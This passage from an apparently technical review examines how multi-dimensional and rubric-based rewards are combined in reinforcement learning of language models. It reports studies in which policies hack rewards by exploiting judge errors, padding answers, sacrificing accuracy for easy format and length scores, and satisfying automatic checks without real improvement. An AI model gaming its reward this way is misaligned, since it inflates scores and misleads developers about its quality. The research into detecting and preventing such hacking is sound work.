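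Liu and colleagues' code experiments may show a mild form of this. When they added the reward for error-free programs, the average share of tests passed fell from 63.4 to 62.0 percent under GDPO but rose from 60.9 to 61.9 percent under GRPO. Verma (2026) is blunter in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors. The chapter on GDPO is titled "GDPO: The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

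Decoupling can also give too much influence to a requirement that nearly every answer meets. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and a single answer, one of the correct ones, exceeds the length limit. With equal weights, the advantages are:

| Answer | GRPO | Decoupled normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and within the limit | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Wrong and within the limit | −0.88 | −0.74 |
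| Correct but too long | −0.88 | −2.87 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer like a wrong one. Decoupled normalisation discourages it almost four times as strongly as a wrong one, because a single failing score among 16 is 3.9 standard deviations below the mean. This may help explain why GDPO controlled length so well in the NVIDIA experiments. The strong penalty is a fault for a developer who cares more about correct answers, and the length reward then needs a much smaller weight.

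How the scores are defined matters as well. Pan and colleagues also reshaped their slide scores so that all layouts beyond a certain threshold counted as equally bad or equally good. Judged by the sum of the four reshaped rewards, the untrained model scored 2.94 and the trained ones as follows:

| | Total normalised | Scores normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Reshaped scores | 3.25 | 3.35 |

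Decoupling helped with the reshaped scores and hurt with the original ones. The gaps are small, but the pattern makes sense because reshaping removes score differences between equally bad layouts. Decoupling would otherwise magnify those differences whenever they were the only ones in a group.

If the only problem is that the scores have different units, a milder option is to divide each score by a standard deviation estimated over many prompts, much as MOSLIM does with its running averages. This puts reasoning, conclusion and coverage on a common scale and keeps their relative weights the same across prompts. A narrow spread in one group then doesn't make a small gap decisive, though answers with the same weighted total would still tie.

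## What happens to each score during training

The formulas for totals and advantages show only which distinctions training can lose, so researchers have to track the separate scores while a policy trains to see which ones are actually lost.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test measures every dimension at regular intervals, on prompts outside the training set. The total score can rise while one of its parts falls, and comparing only the first and last policies can miss a score that rose and then fell.

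The test also needs judges that took no part in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the training rubric's own score is bound to rise, whether the policy has improved or has only learned the judge's quirks. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the same model supplied the reward and evaluated the result. Its count of perfect scores on 81 test prompts rose from 21 to 30. An independent judge's count rose from 25 to 26, but that judge scored newly sampled answers, so part of the gap may be chance. The choice of training judge also affects the results. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one rubric and five different judges, and the test scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. Qwen3-4B, the developer's finished version of the model, scored 0.307.

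Finally, a judge has to rate the answers as a whole, without the rubric, because the rubric may leave out something important. One judge isn't enough, because judges can disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges compared answers from before and after rubric training without seeing any rubric. On science questions, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the answers from before training in 90 percent of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1 percent. On medical questions, both judges preferred the answers from before training. The researchers trained each method three times, which is rare. Most of the results below come from single runs.

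### Three valid scores and a wrong answer

Yuan and colleagues tracked every dimension in the mathematics experiment described at the beginning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 problems. Fixed rules computed the scores for accuracy, format and length, so the model could not gain reward by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Yet accuracy fell from 26 to 9 percent while the total score rose.

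The other two scores were easy to raise. An answer had the right format if it consisted of one marked block of reasoning followed by one marked block with the result. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the length score was

$$r_{\text{len}}=\max\left(1-\frac{\max(L-2800,\,0)}{200},\ 0\right).$$

The length score penalises only answers longer than 2,800 tokens, so a ten-word answer gets full marks for length. Generation stopped at 3,000 tokens, and an answer that reaches that limit normally lacks its closing marker, so it fails on both format and length. On the test problems, the trained policy scored almost the same on the two (94.4 and 94.2 percent). Weighting the three scores equally therefore gave finishing in time almost twice the weight of being correct.

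Yuan and colleagues divide the failure into two stages. In the first, which they call aliasing, different score profiles tie. For example, a short, well-formatted wrong answer ties with a correct answer in the wrong format, and beats a correct answer that fails on both format and length.

In the second stage, shortcut lock-in, most answers are already short and wrong, so fewer groups contain a correct answer to learn from. If every sampled answer had a 26 percent chance of being right, 91 percent of groups of eight would contain at least one correct answer. If that chance fell to 9 percent, only 53 percent of groups would. The real figures are probably lower, because correct answers cluster on the easier problems.

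Lock-in depends on more than the weights. Suppose all eight answers in a group have perfect format and length, and one of them is right. Only accuracy varies, so GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, whatever the weight on accuracy. Such groups give the policy a strong signal, but it comes to produce few of them.

### Weights that follow the lagging score

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recomputes the weights during training. For each dimension $k$, it keeps a running average $\mu_k$, a running standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_k$. With $\bar\mu$ for the mean of the averages, the weights are

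$$U_k=\mathrm{sp}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_k)\big)\left(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}\right)\mathrm{sp}(-k_p\Delta_k),\qquad w_k=K\,\frac{U_k}{\sum_j U_j}.$$

The function $\mathrm{sp}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The three factors raise a dimension's weight when its score lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. In the mathematics runs, $k_s$ and $k_p$ were both 5 and $\lambda$ was 1.

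The failed run reached average scores of 0.09 for accuracy and about 0.94 each for format and length. If the scores are pass-or-fail and have stopped changing, the formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the other two 0.06 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length then earns 2.87, and a wrong answer that passes on both earns 0.13. With equal weights, the wrong answer would earn twice as much as the correct one.

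The table gives average percentages over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed weights of 1, 1 and 1 | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

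In their main results, Yuan and colleagues report an "Overall" score of 75.35 for the failed run and 66.75 for the repaired one. That score is itself an equally weighted sum, so it favors a run that gives up accuracy for larger gains in the other two scores, which is the trade the experiment was meant to expose. Calling the higher-scoring run a failure means giving accuracy more weight than the other two scores.

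Better fixed weights might have been enough. A correct answer without the other two qualities beats a wrong answer with both only if the weight on accuracy exceeds the other two weights combined. The fixed weights in the third row are 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other qualities, so the two answers tie. The experiment tested no fixed weights that favored accuracy more than this, so it shows that adaptive weights worked but not that they were necessary.

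The size of the improvement is also uncertain. When the researchers varied AMRP's settings one at a time, accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 percent, which includes the untrained model's 55.9. Removing the third factor lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, even though heavy smoothing means that factor usually changes the weights by only a few percent. Differences of this size may therefore be due to chance, especially since AIME, one of the test sets, contains only 30 different problems. The evidence that the adaptive weights prevented the 18-point fall is much stronger.

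Fixed weights didn't always cause such a fall. With the same equal weights, accuracy ended at 52.5 percent under GDPO and 54.3 percent under PPO. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved under GRPO from 8.5 to 15.9 percent with equal weights, and to 18.6 percent with adaptive weights. The fall therefore depends on the model and the training algorithm as well as on the weighted sum of the scores.

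### Citations and reward-model heads

In the second setting, policies answered questions using three retrieved passages, with separate rewards for correctness and citation quality. Citing a relevant passage is easier than extracting the right fact from it. In one case, the passages contained the answer, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry that never mentioned him.

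| | Correctness | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 37.1 | 48.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 38.4 | 63.7 |
| Adaptive weights | 43.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 33.7 | 46.8 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.4 | 81.0 |
| Adaptive weights | 65.7 | 85.4 |

Most of the Llama gain comes from the ELI5 questions, where correctness was 14.8 with fixed weights and 65.3 with adaptive ones. On the same 200 test questions, Qwen's correctness rose only from 18.0 to 23.5. The reward and the test score both came from an automatic check of whether the answer implies certain claims, so the Llama policy may have learned to satisfy the check without giving more correct answers. Scoring the answers with a second judge could settle whether it did.

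The third setting is the closest to a multi-headed reward model, because the rewards came from ArmoRM's heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With equal fixed weights, all three scores rose, and Qwen's average went from 57.9 to 78.9. With adaptive weights, the average reached 79.5. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small difference to the high correlation between the heads, which leaves little imbalance to correct.

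As with any correlated heads, the three qualities may have improved together, or the heads may measure much the same thing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because ArmoRM also scored the test answers.

### When the judge makes mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. They used a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only for evaluation. GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched the panel's on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92 percent in both fields.

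To measure how far the policy profits from the training judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues look at criteria that have just earned credit. Let $N_{i,k}=1$ if the training judge accepts criterion $k$ for prompt $i$ now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and let $J_{i,k}=1$ if all three members of the panel reject it. With $w_{i,k}$ for the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

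$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40 percent.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, and the exploitation rate stayed between 15 and 28 percent. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, when the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in exploitation when trained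 with GPT-4o-mini.

The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose that between two checkpoints the policy truly meets 90 more criteria and the judge wrongly credits another 60, all of equal weight. The rate is 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. If real progress later slows to 30 criteria while the mistakes stay at 60, the rate rises to 67 percent. A rising rate therefore shows that real gains are running out, but only the panel's flat score and the fall on HealthBench show that further training did harm.

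The mistakes fall into three kinds. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole (36 percent), credited the answer with something it didn't state (35 percent), or accepted a related point or topic in place of the specific one (29 percent). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. All three kinds would inflate a coverage score, and a coverage head trained on such verdicts would learn to make the same mistakes.

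Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy is to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, its size tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Developers can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which dimension has gone wrong.

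### When the rubric is incomplete

Better judging removed only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it applied the rubric. When the same three models compared the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Rating without the rubric | Before training | After training | Change |
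|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that require something to be absent, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6 percent. Listing the points an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

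The factual correctness score could have fallen without the policy's claims becoming less reliable. When answers to the same prompt met more of the content criteria, they also contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The judges' instructions based the score on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer almost three times as long would therefore lose marks even if each of its claims were as reliable as before, though readers may well care about the number of errors too.

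The overall rating also depends partly on length, because the instructions told the judges to put a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes, and to rate conciseness before giving an overall score. Still, the three judges agreed on the direction of the changes. On HealthBench prompts, completeness rose by 0.84, conciseness fell by 1.38, and overall quality fell by 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their analysis of the rubrics is correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal, but attributes it to adding the criteria together, which lets high scores on some offset low scores on others. In that paper, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

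### Scores that fall inside a rising total

A rubric score may also hide a decline in something the rubric does measure. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on chat, science and medical prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They then sorted the criteria into broader dimensions. For chat there were five: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. If $r_d$ is the weighted share of dimension $d$'s criteria that an answer meets and $W_d$ is the total weight of those criteria, the rubric score is

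$$r=\sum_d \frac{W_d}{\sum_{j}W_{j}}\,r_d.$$

A dimension with many criteria thus gets a large weight, even if nobody chose it.

During chat training, the total kept rising while communication style stagnated. The dimensions overlap, so Xia and colleagues used Cholesky whitening to separate them. This method takes the dimensions in a fixed order and subtracts from each whatever the earlier ones predict. For two standardised scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ with correlation $\rho$, it gives

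$$u_1=z_1,\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-\rho z_1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

After whitening, both communication style and factual reliability declined clearly.

A whitened score can fall even if the quality itself hasn't got worse. Suppose style has a correlation of 0.8 with following instructions. If the score for instructions rises by one standard deviation and the score for style doesn't move, whitened style falls by 1.33 because, at that correlation, style should have improved too. The result also depends on the order in which the dimensions are whitened. Only the last whitened dimension holds just its unique information, although Xia and colleagues describe every dimension that way.

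Looking at the conciseness scores separately is a simpler and more convincing check. The whitened curve had led the researchers to answers padded with irrelevant or repeated items, so they examined the criteria about conciseness, which make up a third of the weight of communication style. The training judge's own scores on those criteria fell steadily. The average for communication style had hidden the fall because it is also a weighted sum of several criteria. A single style head could hide it in the same way.

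### Comparing answers within each dimension

Xia and colleagues trace the divergence to two causes. Some dimensions have far more criteria than others, and some are missing from a prompt's rubric because each rubric covers only two to five. Their remedy for the first cause, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), normalises each dimension separately, as GDPO does, and then averages only over the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers. It standardises this average again within the group to produce the advantage. A dimension with twenty criteria therefore no longer outweighs one with two merely because it has more.

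Hacking usually appears late in training, so the table compares average test scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary rubric score | FRDA | Gain over the ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 72.46 | +5.05 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 83.16 | +3.60 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 49.70 | +8.99 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.68 | +1.92 |

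The gain was smallest on medical questions, where the rubrics' weights were already the most even. The rubric score rose equally fast under both methods, so FRDA doesn't work simply by slowing training down. FRDA also limited padding, with an average answer length of 4,496 at step 600, compared with 5,180 under the other method. The whitened scores still declined under FRDA, but less steeply.

Giving the dimensions equal weights without standardising them produced a score of 64.76 on Arena-Hard, 2.65 points lower than with the ordinary rubric score. Equal weights stop dimensions with many criteria from counting more, but dimensions whose scores vary widely then dominate, as in the simulations by Pan and colleagues.

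To cover dimensions missing from the rubric, Xia and colleagues add the score of Skywork, a reward model trained on overall preferences. The idea is that people's overall preferences reflect qualities that nobody wrote into the rubric. They whiten this score last, so only the part that the rubric dimensions don't predict remains. This method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion, reached 79.58 on Arena-Hard, compared with 78.12 for simply adding the rubric and preference scores. It also whitens the rubric dimensions against one another, so the extra 1.5 points might come from that or from whitening the Skywork score.

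Training on the preference score alone, a single number from an ordinary reward model, produced a better chat policy than FRDA's balancing of five dimensions, scoring 77.08 on Arena-Hard against 72.46. Arena-Hard somewhat favours the preference score, because its judge picks the better answer overall and preference models learn to predict such choices. But balancing the dimensions can't make up for a rubric that omits much of what people value.

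### Dropping criteria and checking for evidence

Two other remedies target the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's test answers. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. A fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would change that judge's scores by the same amount throughout training.

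The proposed remedy removes a random part of the rubric, usually 30 or 50 percent of the criteria, at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so they remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only some of the time. Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions. The gains on science were largest for criteria that require comparisons or limitations. The decline still happened, but on science it shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points.

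Duplicate criteria weaken Rubric Dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised Claude's scores further in both fields and at all three model sizes. In a comparison by Xia and colleagues, FRDA did better than Rubric Dropout on chat and science and about equally well on medical questions.

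Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It did worse than using no remedy (27.0 percent on medical questions). AMRP also gives more weight to scores that vary, but it helped. One plausible reason is that AMRP raised the weight of a mathematical answer check, which is hard to game, while POW3R could raise the weight of criteria that the policy was just learning to game.

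In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to satisfy it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. When the edit removed only generic statements, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1 percent and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0 percent, so deleting the required content instead lowered the rates by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points.

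In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three is used. The method also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts weights during training. It beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, and by about 3 points on the difficult part of HealthBench. Removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench result by only 1.2 points. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, came close to MetaRubric on most tests and beat it slightly on two, so much of MetaRubric's advantage over ordinary GRPO may not come from the rubric.

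### Which causes separate heads could remove

These experiments suggest four causes: easy dimensions, densely scored dimensions, missing dimensions and errors by the judge. Separate heads would help most with dense scoring. If a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, with 24 for coverage, three for reasoning and three for the conclusion, coverage gets 80 percent of the weight. With one head for each dimension, developers have to choose the weights instead of letting the number of criteria determine them. They still have to put the heads' scores on a common scale, or the most variable score will dominate.

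Separate heads alone don't stop a policy from concentrating on an easy dimension. The mathematics policy had three separate, accurate rewards and still sacrificed accuracy. The separate scores made this failure visible and allowed AMRP to change their weights, but only the change in weights prevented it. Among reasoning, conclusion and coverage, coverage is probably the easy dimension, because a policy can raise it by adding text.

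A reward model doesn't measure a dimension until someone builds a head for it. Heads for reasoning, conclusion and coverage would not have caught most of what went wrong in the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues. Padding or a false side remark lowers none of these three scores as long as the argument holds and the conclusion is right. A fourth head for concision and a fifth for false statements would cover those two faults, and an overall preference score might catch others that nobody has thought of.

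Judge errors can themselves cause reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a judge, reproduced reward hacking and located the step at which it began. Splitting the reward into heads doesn't correct such errors, and if one judge labels the data for every head, its errors can spread to all of them. But separate heads make the errors easier to find, because developers can test each head with targeted edits, such as Fan and Yoon's deletions.

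## Training methods that keep the dimensions apart

A policy has one set of weights, so every training method must combine the dimensions at some point, but some do it much later than others. Gates and products turn the score profile into one number immediately. Constraints do too, but the number also depends on the policy's current performance on each dimension. Gradient methods compute how each dimension would change the policy before combining these changes. Other methods train a policy to serve many trade-offs and let the user choose among them. Combining the dimensions later keeps more of the score profile available but usually takes more compute.

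### Rules that stop one score from making up for another

In a weighted sum, high coverage can make up for poor reasoning. The table shows how three other rules rank the same four invented answers. The threshold rule adds the scores but counts coverage only if reasoning is at least 0.8.

| Answer | Reasoning | Conclusion | Coverage | Sum | Product | Minimum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
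| Complete but poorly argued | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.300 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Good, with a loose argument | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.360 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Even | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.336 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Tightly argued but patchy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.144 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Each rule ranks a different answer first. The minimum depends only on the worst score, so a better conclusion doesn't raise the even answer's reward until its coverage improves. With the threshold, a small scoring error can change the reward a lot. If the judge raised the even answer's reasoning score from 0.79 to 0.80, its reward would jump from 1.59 to 2.20. Under every rule, different sets of scores can still produce the same reward. The product, for example, is 0.3 for both (0.3, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0.6, 1).

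Multiplying rewards has not reliably worked better than adding them. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained three small models on science questions with rewards for correctness and format. GRPO on the product gave a higher overall score than GRPO on the sum for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B (44.4 against 41.4), but a lower one for Qwen2.5-1.5B (54.3 against 63.2) and Qwen2.5-3B (67.6 against 68.7). With pass-or-fail rewards, a product also gives no training signal for a group in which no answer passes both tests.

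### Rewards that depend on a harder goal

The threshold rule is a form of conditioned reward, in which an easy dimension earns credit only if a harder one has reached some level $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}}=\begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}}\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues tested this after finding that weights gave them little control. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points under both GRPO and GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

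Under GRPO, a score's weight cancels out when no other score varies within the group. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong and half are too long, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, so the policy learns to be brief. If wrong answers can't earn the length reward, all 16 score zero and the problem has no effect on training. This may not be what happened in the experiment, because Liu and colleagues also used a sampling method that can discard such groups.

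The table gives their results on AIME with the full weight on length.

| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning the length reward on correctness favored accuracy over short answers. With GDPO, accuracy rose slightly instead of falling, but the share of answers over the length limit rose to one in eight. Accuracy was less at risk on easier problems, and it stayed at 93.9 percent on the MATH test. Conditioning also made the reward weights more useful, because lowering the weight on the conditioned length reward steadily increased the share of long answers.

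### Reasoning that counts only when the answer is right

For reasoning and conclusions, the obvious gate is to give full credit for reasoning only if the final answer is correct. Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, tried this on questions about images. They compared a model's steps with reference steps and computed F1, which combines the share of the model's steps that match a reference step with the share of reference steps that the model includes. Their reward is

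$$R=\begin{cases}0.65+0.35\,F_1 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ 0.3\times 0.35\,F_1 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

| Reward | Correct answers | Step F1 | Matched steps in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.9% | 0.480 | 72% |
| Answer only | 44.3% | 0.429 | 70% |
| Sum of answer, steps and format | 44.9% | 0.426 | 74% |
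| Gated | 41.4% | 0.633 | 63% |
| Gated, introduced gradually | 47.5% | 0.633 | 63% |

The policy ignored the reasoning reward when the rewards were summed, but not when they were gated. Barrios and Jin credit the gate, but the formula makes that doubtful, because the gate adds no extra incentive to show steps. Better steps raise the gated reward by the same amount as a sum with the same weights when the answer is right, and by less when it is wrong. A correct answer with no matching steps still receives 0.65, while perfect steps with a wrong answer receive 0.105.

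Barrios and Jin also gave the gated runs a method for removing conflicts between gradients, so gating wasn't the only difference between the runs. The run trained on the summed rewards collapsed around step 600, but the run that rewarded only the answer also broke down by step 1,500, so adding the rewards can't have been the only cause of instability.

The step reward also measures how much of an argument is covered more than how good the argument is. In a second model, InternVL3.5-4B, gated training raised F1 from 0.432 to 0.833 and the average number of steps from 3.8 to 9.5, but the share of matched steps in the right order fell from 78 to 56 percent.

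Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a stricter gate, also for questions about images:

$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,P\,(1+0.15\,S).$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the format is valid, $C$ is 1 if the answer is correct, and $S$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the answer. Each is 0 otherwise. The process score $P$ is the share of the model's steps whose results match a reference solution in order. A wrong answer receives at most 0.10 and a correct one up to about 1.21. Because $P$ counts only the steps the model wrote, a correct answer with a single matching step can receive the full reward. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference may receive much less.

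Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained an average of 4.0 percentage points over their untrained versions. But the training also included worked examples and exercises in spotting errors, and every trained version used the gate, so the experiment can't show how much the gate contributed.

These tests don't measure one drawback of a strict gate. When the conclusion is wrong, the gate no longer scores the reasoning separately, so a careful solution with one slip in the last line earns no more reward than nonsense. Without an answer key, the gate has to rely on a judge's opinion of the conclusion, so the policy gets credit for good reasoning only when it argues for something the judge already accepts.

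### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the same idea to rubrics. When a rubric adds its criteria, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the correct decision to send a patient to hospital, although the reminder is much easier to write. The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups, each covering one phase of a medical consultation. A group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds:

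$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight. If the criteria are independent, making one more likely to hold raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that all the others in its group hold. In a group of three, that chance is 81 percent if the other two each hold 90 percent of the time, but 9 percent if one of them holds only 10 percent of the time. Improving on an easy criterion then adds little reward until the policy improves on the hard one.

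The researchers checked these incentives before training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. With the summed reward, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, the first edit lowered the reward by 0.3 points and the second lowered it by 0.8. Grouping therefore removed the reward for mentioning items without analysing them, but did not give the most important advice more weight.

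They then trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward. Coverage in the table is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
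| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Changing only how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and shorter answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that summing the criteria caused part of the loss. It is weaker evidence for all-or-nothing rules, since partial credit within each group worked equally well.

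A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score also did as well as ProRubric. Scoring each criterion alone and adding the results did worst, which suggests that splitting up a reward may not improve it. In science, however, regrouping the criteria or scoring them overall recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

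None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its level before training. ProRubric still adds the groups together, so extra material can raise the reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Ordinary supervised training on sample answers to the same prompts scored higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. However, it lost more than five points on each of two question-and-answer tests, one medical and one scientific.

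Strict rules can also give every answer in a sampled set the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group, this happened in about two thirds of the sets.

### Constraints with adjustable multipliers

Instead of saying how much coverage a point of reasoning is worth, a developer can set a minimum for reasoning and ask for as much coverage as possible. With $J$ for the policy's average scores and $c$ for the minimum, the problem is

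$$\max_\pi J_{\text{coverage}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{reasoning}}(\pi)\ge c.$$

The usual way to solve it is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$. The result is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_{\text{coverage}}(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_{\text{reasoning}}(\pi)-c\big).$$

Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and the multiplier to lower it. After each step, $\lambda$ becomes

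$$\max\big(0,\ \lambda-\eta\,(J_{\text{reasoning}}-c)\big),$$

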